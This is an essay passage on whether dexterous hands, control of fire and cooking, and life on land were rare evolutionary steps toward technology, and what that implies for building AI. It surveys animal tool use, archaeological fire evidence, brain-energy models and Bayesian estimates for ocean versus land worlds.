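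Rooks are an even clearer case of unused ability. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* reviews experiments in which captive rooks made and modified tools to reach a worm and dropped stones into water to raise its level. Rooks aren't known for using tools in the wild, so an animal that doesn't use tools may still be intelligent enough to do so.

Veronika, a 13-year-old pet cow in Austria, scratches herself with a deck brush, which she picks up with her tongue and holds in her mouth. In a recent study, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg tested her by laying the brush on the ground with the bristles pointing left or right at random. According to Vetmeduni's *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, she preferred the bristles for her back and switched to the handle for softer areas such as her udder. She scratched her back with broad sweeps and used careful,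 narrow movements lower down. Until then, the only solid evidence of an animal using different parts of one tool for different purposes had come from chimpanzees. Veronika is only one cow, and most cows never have her long life, open meadow or supply of things to pick up.

The organ does affect what an animal can do, though. *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* describes a young male, Kandula, who moved a cube and stood on it to reach food, but neither he nor the females in the study used sticks to get it. An elephant smells and feels with its trunk, so holding a stick may make it harder to find the food. Octopuses have eight flexible arms with suckers that grip and taste, and some carry coconut shells to hide in. Their arms may be good enough for simple building, in which case their short lives and underwater habitat are bigger obstacles to technology than their arms.

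A tool can also make a problem harder to understand. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* discusses experiments in which apes had to move food past traps in a vertical maze. Apes that could push the food with their fingers learned to avoid the traps more readily than inexperienced apes that had to use a stick. An animal with good hands may therefore need less intelligence for some tasks than an animal without them.

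None of these animals has come close to smelting metal. A beak or a mouth is a single gripping organ, so the animal has nothing equally precise to hold the work steady. Working with a beak or mouth also keeps the animal's eyes close to whatever it is hammering or heating. Technology probably requires being able to grip firmly, move things precisely and hold two objects at once, but a pair of trunks or four well-placed arms might do as well as hands.

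### People born without hands

Even if hands helped to shape the human brain, studies of people born without them suggest that a person does not need hands to develop a normal mind. *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex* (Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2017) examines a part of the visual system that responds to both hands and tools. The Harvard Gazette (2017) reported that four of the five participants born without hands had this overlap in responses, so it can develop without the experience of watching one's own hands use tools.

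Many people born without hands use their feet for everyday tasks. Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, scanned such people to find out whether the brain regions that normally guide the hand depend on having one. They found evidence that part of this system is organized around actions, such as reaching, rather than around a particular body part. *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* (Neuroscience News) describes a later study in which areas that normally control handheld tools were active when participants used tools with their feet.

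Fingers don't seem essential for arithmetic either, though children often learn to count on them. In *Typical basic numerical abilities despite congenital absence of sensorimotor finger experience*, Andres, Pesenti and Vannuscorps tested an adult born without seven fingers and found typical abilities in comparing, adding, subtracting and multiplying numbers.

These studies are small and none measured general intelligence, but they are good evidence that an individual human brain doesn't need practice with hands to develop normally in the ways they tested. They are not evidence against the coevolution hypothesis, because the participants inherited their brains from ancestors who had hands. Over millions of years, the advantages of hands could have led to selection for genes that produce a brain that now develops without them. We therefore have a reasonably clear answer to whether a person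 needs hands to be intelligent, but not to whether a lineage needs hands to evolve intelligence.

### Were hands a hard step that matters for AI?

On the first of the five questions, technology probably needs a precise and powerful way of handling things as well as intelligence, but it doesn't need a human hand. People who use their feet for everyday tasks show that another limb can do much of what a hand does if the brain can control it.

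The parts of this ability don't look extremely rare. Hundreds of primate species have grasping hands, although they all inherited the basic design from a common ancestor. Koalas and chameleons independently evolved ways to grip a branch with some digits opposing others. Walking on two legs evolved in dinosaurs as well as in hominins. The combination of two dexterous hands and upright walking that leaves them free seems to have evolved only once, and nobody knows how unlikely that was.

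It's also unclear what kind of step the evolution of dexterous hands was. Carnivores' paws may be close to a fixed condition, settled long before they could matter for technology. Primates had grasping hands at least 55 million years ago. The later improvements could have involved a random wait, but several look like small adjustments to existing bones and muscles, so a wait of billions of years is hard to believe. If freeing the hands was nevertheless a hard step, and it happened in our own line after the split from chimpanzees, the dates leave very little room for another hard step in the evolution of the brain.

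A better hand doesn't directly make an animal better at reasoning, and an engineer doesn't need to build a hand to build a mind, though a robot that handles objects needs something similar. In these two respects, hands look like a clear non-cognitive precondition of technology.

Dexterous hands become a mixed case if they also made intelligence worth evolving. As with long life, much then depends on how readily larger brains evolved once hands were dexterous enough.

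Only the hominins provide evidence on this question, and it is ambiguous. *Homo* evolved a large brain within about two million years of the improvement in the thumb. *Paranthropus* lasted from about 2.8 to 1.0 million years ago without evolving one, even though at least one of its species had hands that could probably make tools. Perhaps its brain could not easily have improved. But it also ate tougher food and may have had less to gain from tools, and *Homo* may already have occupied the way of life in which a larger brain would have been an advantage.

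## Control of fire and cooking

Fire, like the hand, may have changed the brain as well as what people could build. Pottery, metals and engines depend on fire, and cooked food may have supplied the energy for a larger brain. Whether cooking could have had that effect depends on when people first controlled fire. Archaeologists disagree about the date, partly because controlling fire can mean using one lit by lightning, keeping one going, or making a new one.

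### Using natural fire

*The discovery of fire by humans* (Gowlett, 2016) suggests that hominins first benefited from fire by searching burnt ground for food. A grass fire exposes eggs, lizards and rodents, and cooks some of them. Searching for them requires no control over the fire and leaves no traces that archaeologists could distinguish from those of an ordinary wildfire.

The best early evidence of controlled fire comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, about 30 meters from the entrance, where wildfires don't reach. *Microstratigraphic evidence of in situ fire in the Acheulean strata* (2012) reported burnt bone and plant ash there from about a million years ago.

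Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, extended this record with the bones of small animals that owls had eaten and coughed up in pellets. They shone blue light on the bones and looked at them through a red filter, which makes burnt bone glow red. They also used infrared spectroscopy, which detects a change in bone mineral heated above about 537 °C. They tested 32 white and grey bones from an older layer of the cave, and both methods identified all of them as burnt. That layer is between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old, and the types of tools and animals in it fit an age near the older end. The fur and feathers in the pellets would have burnt easily once someone brought fire into the cave, so the burnt bones don't show that people were cooking.

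Marin-Monfort and colleagues think that hominins carried burning material from wildfires into the cave and kept it alight until it burnt out. They found no evidence of cooking. In *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016), Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues rated the million-year-old evidence as weak because they saw no clear association with human activity. Signs of fire deep in the cave, in two separate layers, have since strengthened the case for human involvement.

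Some open-air sites may preserve fires of similar age or older. At Koobi Fora and Chesowanja in Kenya, archaeologists found reddened sediment or lumps of baked clay near stone tools about 1.4 to 1.5 million years old. A burning tree stump or a grass fire could have left the same traces, so these sites are much less convincing evidence of controlled fire.

### Keeping a fire going

Natural fires are seasonal, so a group that wants fire all year has to keep one alight. Someone has to collect fuel and protect the fire from rain. Gowlett argues that this pushes a group towards a division of labor, with some members guarding the fire while others look for food.

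The evidence for control of fire is repeated burning in the same spots. At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, archaeologists found clusters of tiny burnt flint pieces, which they call "phantom hearths", in layers roughly 700,000 to 800,000 years old. A wildfire would probably have burnt flint across the whole surface. Charcoal appears at ten levels, so people seem to have had fire there over many generations.

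These clusters don't show whether people kept each fire alive for long or collected a new one every dry season. The purpose of the fires is also uncertain. Cornélio and colleagues mention light, warmth and protection from predators and insects as alternatives to cooking.

Signs of fire become much more common from about 400,000 years ago, but they are still patchy. Gowlett cites a cave at Tautavel in southern France, where excavators have recovered more than half a million flints and bones. None of those older than 400,000 years shows signs of burning.

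### Making fire

In December 2025, a team led by the British Museum reported in *Nature* that people had made fire about 400,000 years ago at Barnham in eastern England. Davis's *400,000-year-old Neanderthal Fire-Making Technology* describes how the team found a patch of reddened clay about half a meter across, with four heat-cracked handaxes nearby. Tests showed that the clay had been heated in place, more than once, to over 700 °C.

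The argument that people lit these fires themselves rests mainly on two small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite can occur naturally in chalk country, so the team had to show that it was rare around Barnham. Over 36 years, one of its geologists had identified 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the area, and none was pyrite. The team concluded that people had brought the pyrite to Barnham to make fire.

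The weakest point in the evidence is that nobody has found marks on the flint or pyrite from striking them together, according to Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized*. In *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025), the archaeologist Wil Roebroeks said that the team seemed "to be stretching the evidence". Another archaeologist, Dennis Sandgathe, is convinced but thinks that fire-making was very rare. He points out that dozens of other sites from this part of the Stone Age have been excavated and none has produced pyrite. He suspects that small, isolated groups repeatedly discovered and forgot how to make fire.

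The lack of pyrite elsewhere is not strong evidence that fire-making was rare, because pyrite breaks down in humid air. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* gives this as one reason so few early fire-making tools survive. Before the Barnham report, the oldest accepted evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old and came from Neanderthal sites in France, so the earliest date for fire-making depends heavily on how one interprets two small stones.

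### Why technology needs combustion

Fire turns soft clay into pottery and bricks, and it lets people extract metal from ore and cast it. Copper melts at 1,083 °C and iron at 1,535 °C. Until the early industrial era, people reached such temperatures by burning wood and charcoal in air. Engines later turned the heat of burning fuel into motion.

Balbi and Frank (2023) consider whether another species could manage without combustion by using focused sunlight, volcanic heat or a natural nuclear reactor. But wood is portable, available over much of a planet's land, and keeps burning once lit. Focusing sunlight well enough to melt metal takes good mirrors or lenses, which are hard to make without a furnace. Fluorine or chlorine could in principle replace oxygen, but they are too reactive to build up in an atmosphere, and fires that use them are hard to control. Fire can't burn under water, and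 intelligent sea creatures would have no easy substitute.

Open fires need more oxygen than animals do. Balbi and Frank bring together these limits for air like ours:

| Oxygen in the air | What it allows or prevents |
|---|---|
| 2% | Enough for animals about a millimeter long with a simple circulation |
| 12% | Probably enough for animals the size of the smallest mammals |
| 16% | Paper does not burn below this level |
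| 18.5% | Ignition is strongly inhibited below this level |
| 20% | Ignition is reliable above this level |
| 21% | Today's air |
| 25% | Wildfires might suppress land plants above this level (disputed) |
| 35% | Probably the most that land plants could survive |

They conclude that controlled fire would be problematic below 18% oxygen and probably infeasible below 16%.

These percentages wouldn't apply unchanged to a planet with much less nitrogen. Nitrogen absorbs heat from a flame, so the proportion of oxygen matters as well as the amount. Wood burns in mountain towns at 5,000 meters, where a breath contains only about half as much oxygen as at sea level, because oxygen still makes up 21% of the air. A planet with thin air and little nitrogen might therefore have fires with less oxygen than they need on Earth.

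The oxygen threshold for fire excludes roughly 91% of Earth's history, because oxygen took so long to reach its modern level. Even in the last 400 million years, oxygen may have fallen below the threshold for a few tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago. That would exclude less than one additional percentage point. A species with human-level minds that evolved in that period could have worked stone and wood but not metal.

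Low oxygen probably delayed fire on Earth, but on other planets it may prevent fire permanently. Animals on a planet whose atmosphere stayed at 15% oxygen might evolve large brains but could never light a fire.

Earth's oxygen level is only slightly above the threshold for fire, perhaps because of wildfires rather than luck. If oxygen rises until wildfires begin to kill the plants that produce it, a planet with forests would tend to settle at a level where fires burn. Some researchers dispute this, because moist plants may survive in air with more than 30% oxygen. The idea would also explain only why oxygen stops rising, not why it gets high enough for fires to burn.

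### The cooking hypothesis

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has proposed that cooking drove the evolution of the human body. Early hominins in open country would have run short of fruit in the dry season and had to rely more on meat and tubers, which cooking makes softer and easier to digest. Wrangham and his colleagues think that *Homo erectus* began to cook about 1.7 million years ago, when its teeth became smaller and its body took on roughly modern proportions. The energy saved on chewing and digestion could have supported a larger brain.

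The human brain uses 20% of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its mass, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, which argues that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. The share is even larger in childhood, when the brain's use of glucose peaks at about two thirds of the energy the body uses at rest, according to *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*.

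Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, turned this into a calculation of feeding time. For a primate that weighs M kilograms and has N neurons, their model amounts to this:

Hours of feeding per day = (70 × M<sup>0.75</sup> + 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> × N) / (25.4 × M<sup>0.526</sup>)

The top line is the number of kilocalories the animal needs per day, for its body and then for its neurons. The bottom line is the energy it gets from an hour of eating raw food, based on ten species of living primates. As an animal gets heavier, its needs grow faster than its intake, so a large body leaves less energy for neurons. With eight hours of feeding a day, a 25-kilogram primate could support 53 billion neurons, but a 75-kilogram primate only 30 billion.

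In this model, a person who weighs 70 kilograms and has 86 billion neurons needs about 2,200 kilocalories a day, including about 520 for the brain. Eating like an ape would provide about 237 kilocalories an hour, so the person would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel thought this too long to be practical and concluded that *Homo erectus* had probably overcome the limit by cooking.

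### Objections to the cooking hypothesis

Cornélio and colleagues object that early hominins didn't eat like apes. They also assume that hominins were more active, so the same 70-kilogram person would need about 3,000 kilocalories a day. That person would have to forage for 12 hours a day at 250 kilocalories an hour, six hours at 500, or four at 750.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how much food a hominin could get in an hour. Cornélio and colleagues think 500 kilocalories is realistic because modern hunter-gatherers get between 430 and 1,000. But modern hunter-gatherers cook and have better weapons than *Homo erectus* had, so their success is weak evidence that a hominin without fire could have done nearly as well.

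Meat could have raised the yield without cooking. Gorillas eat many leaves, which might alone explain their long feeding times, as National Geographic noted when it reported the 2012 calculation. Cut marks on bones show that hominins were butchering animals by 2.6 million years ago, well before *Homo erectus*. Cornélio and colleagues cite experiments by Zink and Lieberman in which processing meat and tubers with simple stone tools reduced the amount and force of chewing. Slicing and pounding could therefore have provided some of the benefits of cooking long before hominins cooked.

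The direct evidence about cooked meat conflicts. Rachel Carmody and her colleagues found that mice got more energy from cooked meat and tubers than from raw. Cornélio and colleagues repeated the experiment with beef for four days and found no advantage. Mice on cooked beef ate more but did not gain more weight. This result doesn't refute Wrangham's idea, because tubers are central to his idea and the experiment left them out.

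The fire record is a more serious problem. Some *Homo erectus* fossils from 1.8 to 1.6 million years ago have brains of 850 to 900 cubic centimeters, compared with about 450 in *Australopithecus* and 1,350 today. More than 40% of the growth therefore came before the securely dated fires at Wonderwerk. Cornélio and colleagues plotted the largest known brains of hominin species over four million years and found steady growth, with no jump when evidence of fire appears.

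A defender of the cooking hypothesis can reply that fires rarely leave traces. Gowlett counts at most five sites with evidence of burning between two and one million years ago, among hundreds with stone tools or other remains. *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)* (Stepka, Azuri et al., 2022) reports that spectroscopy detected burning at a site in Israel where nobody had seen signs of it. If the older layer at Wonderwerk is close to 1.8 million years old, hominins were using fire at about the time the hypothesis requires.

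But using fire occasionally isn't enough to support a larger brain. The hypothesis requires hominins to have cooked regularly for over a million years, and regular cooking should have left many more traces than an occasional fire from a lightning strike. The half a million finds at Tautavel are hard to reconcile with a species that depended on cooked food. Cooking may well have helped the brain grow during the last half million years, when fire was common, but meat and stone tools better explain the earlier growth.

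### Why the energy limit doesn't apply to AI designers

Even if cooking did enlarge the human brain, it did so by removing a limit on how much one animal could eat. A brain that uses 520 kilocalories a day runs on about 25 watts. An electric kettle uses about 2,000 watts, enough for 80 such brains. An artificial system might need far more power than a brain to do the same work, which would make it expensive. But its designers can buy more electricity, while a hominin was limited to the food it could find and digest in a day.

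If energy was the main obstacle, that would support the evolutionary argument. It would mean that a brain design that worked better at larger sizes had already evolved, and that only a lack of food kept brains from getting larger. The number of neurons in the human brain fits this account, since it is about what one would expect in a primate brain of our size. But neuron counts don't show whether the wiring also had to change.

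The feeding-time formula suggests that energy wasn't the only obstacle. In the model, one extra hour of eating a day would let a 70-kilogram primate support nearly 40 billion more neurons, more than a gorilla's 33 billion. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a 110-kilogram gorilla could support about as many neurons as *Homo erectus* if it lost ten kilograms. An extra hour matters to an animal that already eats for most of the day, but a moderately better diet could support a much larger brain. Many animals must have had such an improvement without evolving human-level minds.

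Extra food also doesn't make intelligence useful. An animal with calories to spare can grow a bigger body or have more young instead of growing a larger brain. As with long life, the implication for AI depends on whether the rare part was selection for intelligence or the changes in the brain that produced it.

### Whether controlling fire takes a better mind

Using natural fire does not seem to require much intelligence. Hawks and many other birds follow fires to catch fleeing animals, and people have occasionally seen cheetahs wait near a fire for the same reason. Savanna chimpanzees in West Africa are aware of nearby fires. In northern Australia, kites and falcons reportedly carry burning sticks to unburnt grass, apparently to flush out prey. If the reports are right, these birds can spread a fire, but they don't feed one or keep it for later.

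Keeping a fire going requires more foresight. *Early evidence of fire in south-western Europe* studies a cave in Portugal with fires about 400,000 years old. It argues that controlling fire took "a complex mind" that could predict how a fire would behave and how much fuel it would need. Someone has to gather wood while the fire is still burning well, hours before the wood is of any benefit.

Making fire also depends on knowledge. The people at Barnham would have had to know where to find pyrite, how to strike it and which materials catch a spark, such as certain dried fungi. They would also have had to teach all this to their children. If Sandgathe is right that groups often forgot how to make fire, those who forgot probably had much the same brains as those who knew. Small, isolated groups could have lost the skill because one or two skilled people died.

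The control of fire is therefore mostly something intelligence made possible, not a gain in intelligence. A chimpanzee beside a campfire would not immediately reason any better. Evenings by the fire may have encouraged conversation and storytelling over many generations, as Davis suggests, but that is hard to test.

It is risky to attribute human control of fire to the luck of having the right body. No other living animal controls fire, perhaps partly because none plans well enough. If the planning needed to keep a fire going was extremely hard to evolve, then the hard step was cognitive.

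### Fire and the five questions

Technology almost certainly requires combustion, because the high temperatures needed for metalworking are so hard to reach without it. The case that technology requires cooking is much weaker. People today depend on cooked food, but a species with a different gut or a richer diet might learn to work metal without cooking its food.

There is little good evidence that control of fire was hard to achieve, even though it looks unique. *Burn Selection*, a 2026 paper on how burns shaped human evolution, states that every preindustrial human culture could make fire or at least maintain it. Neanderthals may have made fire before *Homo sapiens* existed, and different groups may have invented the technique independently. This suggests that hominins with large brains, free hands and access to natural fires didn't need another stroke of enormous luck to control fire.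 Because these groups are all closely related, their success doesn't show that a crow or an elephant could easily do the same.

Low oxygen delayed fire on Earth. Hominins seem to have learned to control fire in stages, over a million years or more, as they learned to carry, keep and make it. If one of those stages was nevertheless a hard step in Carter's sense, its date leaves very little room for another hard step in the human brain.

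Combustion lets minds do more without improving them. Cooking is a mixed case, because it may have provided the energy for larger brains, though probably not when our ancestors' brains first began to expand. AI engineers don't have to reproduce combustion or cooking, but they do have to build systems that can plan ahead as well as someone who keeps a fire going. The rarity of fire use among animals gives no reason to think that a larger energy supply would produce this ability by itself.

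## Life on land

Fire can't burn under water, so a species that never left the sea could be very intelligent and still have no metals or engines. In that respect, dry land looks like a clear non-cognitive precondition of technology. But some researchers think life on land also favored better brains, which would make dry land a mixed case, like hands.

### Intelligence in the sea

Whales and dolphins (cetaceans) are the best evidence that high intelligence can exist in water. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan, 2023) lists abilities found in cetaceans and other sea animals. Dolphins can recognize themselves in a mirror. They communicate in complex ways, and each bottlenose dolphin has its own whistle that identifies it to others. Cetaceans also learn songs and ways of hunting from one another, so groups of the same species can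 have different cultures. Some dolphins off Western Australia use tools, wearing sponges on their snouts for protection as they search the seabed for food. Various sea animals can also tell numbers apart and show self-control.

These abilities fall well short of proving Moravec's suggestion that dolphins are as good as people at many kinds of problem solving. Dolphins and other cetaceans show that a highly intelligent animal can live in water, but not that one could have evolved in an ocean without land. Their ancestors were land mammals that returned to the sea about 50 million years ago, already equipped with lungs, warm blood and a mammal's brain. Octopuses, whose ancestors never lived on land, are better evidence on that point, though nobody has shown that their intelligence approaches ours.

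### What water prevents

Working metal takes great heat, and there are few sources of it in the sea. Lingam and colleagues consider hot springs on the sea floor, some of which exceed 400 °C, and underwater volcanoes, whose lava starts out well above 1,000 °C. The springs could melt tin or lead but not copper. Lava can be hot enough for copper, but it starts to cool as soon as it meets the water. Some other chemical reaction might replace burning as a source of heat, but they know of no concrete example. A sea species would also have to dig its ores out of the sea floor, often under great pressure.

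Electricity would also be hard to use in seawater, which conducts it, so current would leak out of any bare wire. Stern and Gerya (2024) argue in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* that a civilization able to send signals into space must understand both fire and electricity, and that this understanding is unlikely to develop in seawater.

Water is also about 800 times as dense as air. Drag is roughly proportional to the density of the fluid, so the same object moving at the same speed meets about 800 times as much drag in water. Lingam and colleagues suggest that this might keep sea animals from ranging widely, and that animals with small ranges might have less use for intelligence.

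This argument is not very convincing, because swimmers can go more slowly. Lingam and colleagues cite a rule that the best speed for a swimmer is about a ninth of that for a runner or flier. The power needed to overcome drag rises with the cube of speed, so at a ninth of the speed a swimmer needs almost no extra power, even though water is much denser than air. Some whales migrate thousands of kilometers a year.

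Drag is a better reason to expect little technology under water. A thrown stone stops almost at once, and a hammer loses much of its force. Fast swimmers also benefit from a smooth body without projecting limbs. Dolphins still have finger bones, but these are inside flippers that can't grip anything.

None of this would stop a sea animal from working on a beach if it could reach one, but that requires a world with land. Lingam and colleagues count amphibious species as land species if some essential part of their life depends on land.

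### The odds of finding ourselves on land

If oceans can produce technology, it is surprising that ours arose on land, because oceans appear to be far more common. Lingam and colleagues assume 0.1 rocky planets per star at a distance where surface water can stay liquid. At most about 10% of these have both land and oceans, and about 35% have only ocean on the surface. Many more oceans probably lie under ice, as on Jupiter's moon Europa.

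| Habitat | Worlds per star | Number for each world with land |
|---|---|---|
| Land and surface oceans | 0.01 | 1 |
| Surface ocean without land | 0.035 | 3.5 |
| Ocean under ice | About 100 | About 10,000 |

The next step is to estimate how likely each kind of world is to produce a technological species. If such species appear at a constant average rate of λ per billion years on a world that stays habitable for t billion years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. Lingam and colleagues take t to be 10 for land and 1 for oceans, since small icy worlds may keep their oceans liquid for only about a billion years.

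Call these chances p<sub>L</sub> for land and p<sub>O</sub> for oceans, and let r be the number of land habitats divided by the number of ocean habitats, or 0.0001. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that a randomly chosen habitat with a technological species is on land is:

r × p<sub>L</sub> / (r × p<sub>L</sub> + p<sub>O</sub>)

Suppose that technology arises at the same rate in both habitats. If the rate is very low, each habitat's chance of producing it is close to λt, so a land habitat is ten times as likely to do so as an ocean. That raises the odds for land from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the rate is so high that technology is almost certain everywhere, the extra time makes no difference and the odds stay at 1 in 10,000. A rate of one per four billion years, roughly the time it took on Earth, gives about 1 in 2,400.

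We could simply be a fluke. Lingam and colleagues offer three other explanations, each of which would make land at least about as likely as ocean:

- Technology could arise at least 1,000 times more slowly in oceans, for example because sea species have no fire.
- Oceans could be suitable for only about a million years instead of a billion. Oxygen might take over a billion years to build up beneath the ice, and by then the ocean might be close to freezing solid.
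- Suitable conditions could be 1,000 to 10,000 times rarer among ocean worlds than among worlds with land. Many oceans may lack oxygen or phosphorus, and in very deep ones a layer of high-pressure ice may separate the water from the rock below.

They doubt that the second explanation could account for such a large difference, but think observations are unlikely to distinguish between the three soon.

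Even a small initial belief in one of these explanations is enough to make it more likely than a fluke. Suppose you thought there was a 1% chance that technology practically never arises in oceans, and otherwise expected it to arise equally easily in both habitats, which would make the odds of finding yourself on land 1 in 2,400. Finding yourself on land would then raise that 1% to about 96%. The problems with fire and metal are a reason to start well above 1%.

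### The count of buried oceans

The figure of 10,000 to 1 comes almost entirely from oceans under ice. Without them, ocean worlds outnumber worlds with land by only 3.5 to 1. If both stayed habitable for the same time, the chance of finding ourselves on land would be about 22%, which needs no special explanation.

The estimate of 100 buried oceans per star is very uncertain. It includes icy bodies far from their stars, and it may be too low, since the studies behind it allow for as many as 1,000. Whether the oceans are suitable for large, active animals matters more than how many there are. The model assumes that a buried ocean is as likely as a planet with land to have the right conditions, but Lingam and colleagues say this default may be wrong.

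That default seems generous. Sunlight can't reach an ocean beneath kilometers of ice, so plants can't supply it with food and oxygen as they do on Earth. Animals that use oxygen get about ten times as much energy from the same food as those that don't. If only one buried ocean in 10,000 could support animals that use oxygen, there would be about as many suitable oceans as worlds with land. The third explanation is therefore quite plausible for buried oceans, even before we consider whether their inhabitants could build anything.

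### Minds that the model leaves out

Lingam and colleagues limit the reference class to species with a high level of technology as well as culture and language. Dolphins as intelligent as people would not count without technology. The model therefore can't help us decide whether oceans rarely produce intelligent species or often produce ones that can't build anything, because it gives the same odds in both cases.

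A wider reference class would again favor the view that human-level minds are rare. If such minds arose equally easily in water and on land, and water prevented only technology, about one in 2,400 species with such minds would live on land. The fact that we live on land would then be strong evidence against that hypothesis.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our living on land is not puzzling, because the number of people in our position is the same whether or not oceans are full of other civilizations.

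Lingam and colleagues also mention the possibility that only land species ask why they live on land. A species under ice couldn't see the stars and might never learn that other kinds of world exist. But this wouldn't apply to species in open oceans, which could see the sky from the surface.

### Long sight and planning

The argument that life on land led to better minds starts with evidence about eyes. In *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017), MacIver, Schmitz and colleagues compared the eye sockets of fossil fish and early four-limbed animals. The average socket grew from 13 to 36 millimeters across over about 12 million years, long before fins became limbs suited to land. The eyes also moved from the sides of the head to the top.

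According to The Conversation's *The eyes have it*, the researchers then modeled how well eyes of different sizes would see in conditions from deep water to daylight in air. Larger eyes let an animal see barely any farther in water but were very valuable in air. MacIver and Schmitz therefore think these animals hunted like crocodiles, watching for prey on the shore from just above the water line. Northwestern University's *Vision not limbs led fish onto land 385 million years ago* (2017) adds that one group later returned to living entirely underwater, and its eyes became smaller again. This is what we would expect if large eyes were useful mainly in air.

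Animals can see roughly 100 times as far in air as in water, so they can spot things in a space about a million (100<sup>3</sup>) times as large. *A short natural history of mental time travels* points out that most of what a fish can see is already within striking range, so a quick reaction helps it more than careful thought. An animal that sees a predator far away has time to compare several ways of escaping.

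*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) describes a computer simulation that tested when planning is useful. A simulated prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey, chased it three quarters of the time, and otherwise moved at random.

The prey used either habit or planning. When using habit, it chose a complete route that had worked before and followed it without reacting to the predator. When planning, it imagined up to 5,000 future situations before each move and chose again after the predator had moved. Mugan and MacIver represented open water with an empty grid and let the prey see only one to five squares ahead. They represented land by adding obstacles and letting the prey see as far as these allowed.

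In the empty grid, the prey survived more often when it could see farther, but habit worked about as well as planning at every range. The successful routes were nearly all alike and mostly followed the edges. Habit also did as well as planning on land with very few or very many obstacles. Planning was clearly better only at intermediate levels of clutter, where the prey could use obstacles to hide from the predator or mislead it, and it lost this advantage when Mugan and MacIver shortened the prey's sight.

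They then compared the grids with measurements of gaps in real habitats. The grids where planning had an advantage resembled savanna, with open ground between patches of cover. In those that resembled coral reefs, salt marshes or flat seabeds, planning had no significant advantage.

The simulation differs greatly from real evolution. The prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior, and it could move in only two dimensions. The habits came from the planner's own successful runs, so the tie in open water shows only that a fixed routine is good enough once an animal has it, not how a fish would find one.

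Whales and dolphins can also sense distant things by echolocation, which Mugan and MacIver note has a much longer range than vision under water. But if planning evolved on land, dolphins may have inherited the beginnings of it, because their ancestors had lived there for over 300 million years. The best evidence of planning among invertebrates comes from jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Both have unusually sharp eyes, which fits the emphasis on vision, but cephalopods have never lived on land.

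Land may be linked to better brains in other ways. *Neuroscience needs evolution* mentions that controlling jointed limbs required new brain circuits, so some of the growth in land animals' brains may not have improved their planning. Lingam and colleagues cite a study by Vermeij in which 11 of 13 high-performance innovations since about 440 million years ago may have appeared first or only on land. Land may therefore have encouraged many kinds of innovation, not just planning.

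### Continents and plate tectonics

Dry land could be rare because it requires the right amount of water. Stern and Gerya estimate that on a planet like ours, water must make up between 0.007% and 0.027% of the mass, or 0.3 to 1.2 times the water in Earth's oceans. More water would flood nearly all the continents. Less would expose the ridges where new ocean floor forms, which they think would prevent stable plate tectonics, the movement of large pieces of a planet's outer shell. They expect planets to range from completely dry to about 55% water, and conclude that only 0.02% to 1% of habitable planets have large continents and oceans.

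They think long-lasting plate tectonics is also needed. On their account, its modern form began between about 1,000 and 541 million years ago and made complex life evolve faster, because eroding mountains released nutrients, more oxygen built up, and moving continents created and destroyed habitats. They estimate that fewer than 17% of planets could sustain plate tectonics, because only about a third of stars have a suitable composition and about half of rocky planets are too small. Multiplying this fraction by the earlier one gives less than one planet in 500 at the high end and less than one in 30,000 at the low end.

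Stern and Gerya use this product in the Drake equation as the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence and civilization. This in effect assumes that minds and civilizations always follow once a planet has life, continents and lasting plate tectonics, so their result can't be evidence that minds evolve easily.

Stern and Gerya's estimate for land also depends heavily on an assumption. They divide the range of acceptable water content by the whole possible range, which treats every percentage as equally likely. If every order of magnitude between 0.001% and 10% were equally likely, about 15% of Earth-sized planets would have an acceptable amount. They checked their estimate against a published simulation of planet formation, which gave 0.06% to 0.22%, but the simulation covered only planets around red dwarfs, which are smaller and cooler than the Sun.

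Lingam and colleagues used the same simulation to support their figure of up to 10%, so the estimate depends heavily on how strictly a planet with land and oceans is defined. Under the stricter definitions, planets covered by ocean would outnumber those with land by a few hundred to one. It would then be surprising that we live on land, even if there were no buried oceans.

Other researchers are less strict. Stern and Gerya acknowledge a model by Korenaga and colleagues in which some land would remain until the Earth had two to three times its current surface water. That would double or triple the acceptable range. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* cites an estimate by Höning and Spohn that a few percent of planets have a favorable balance of land and water, and describes the likelihood of plate tectonics as hard to judge.

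The need for plate tectonics is more doubtful than the need for land. Many geologists think that plate tectonics began more than 2.5 billion years ago, in which case its start can't explain why animals appeared so late. Some models suggest that planets without moving plates could recycle enough carbon to keep their climates stable. *Water Versus Land on Temperate Rocky Planets* (Guimond, Spohn and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear from the Earth's history whether the planet needed both land and water to stay habitable for so long. But even if a planet without land could support life for billions of years, it might never produce technology.

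### Land and the limit on hard steps

Technology probably needs access to dry land, but we can't tell from the Earth alone how rare land is. Guimond and colleagues expect that large future telescopes may be able to map land and water on planets around other stars, because the two reflect light differently. We would then be able to count planets with land directly instead of relying on the present estimates.

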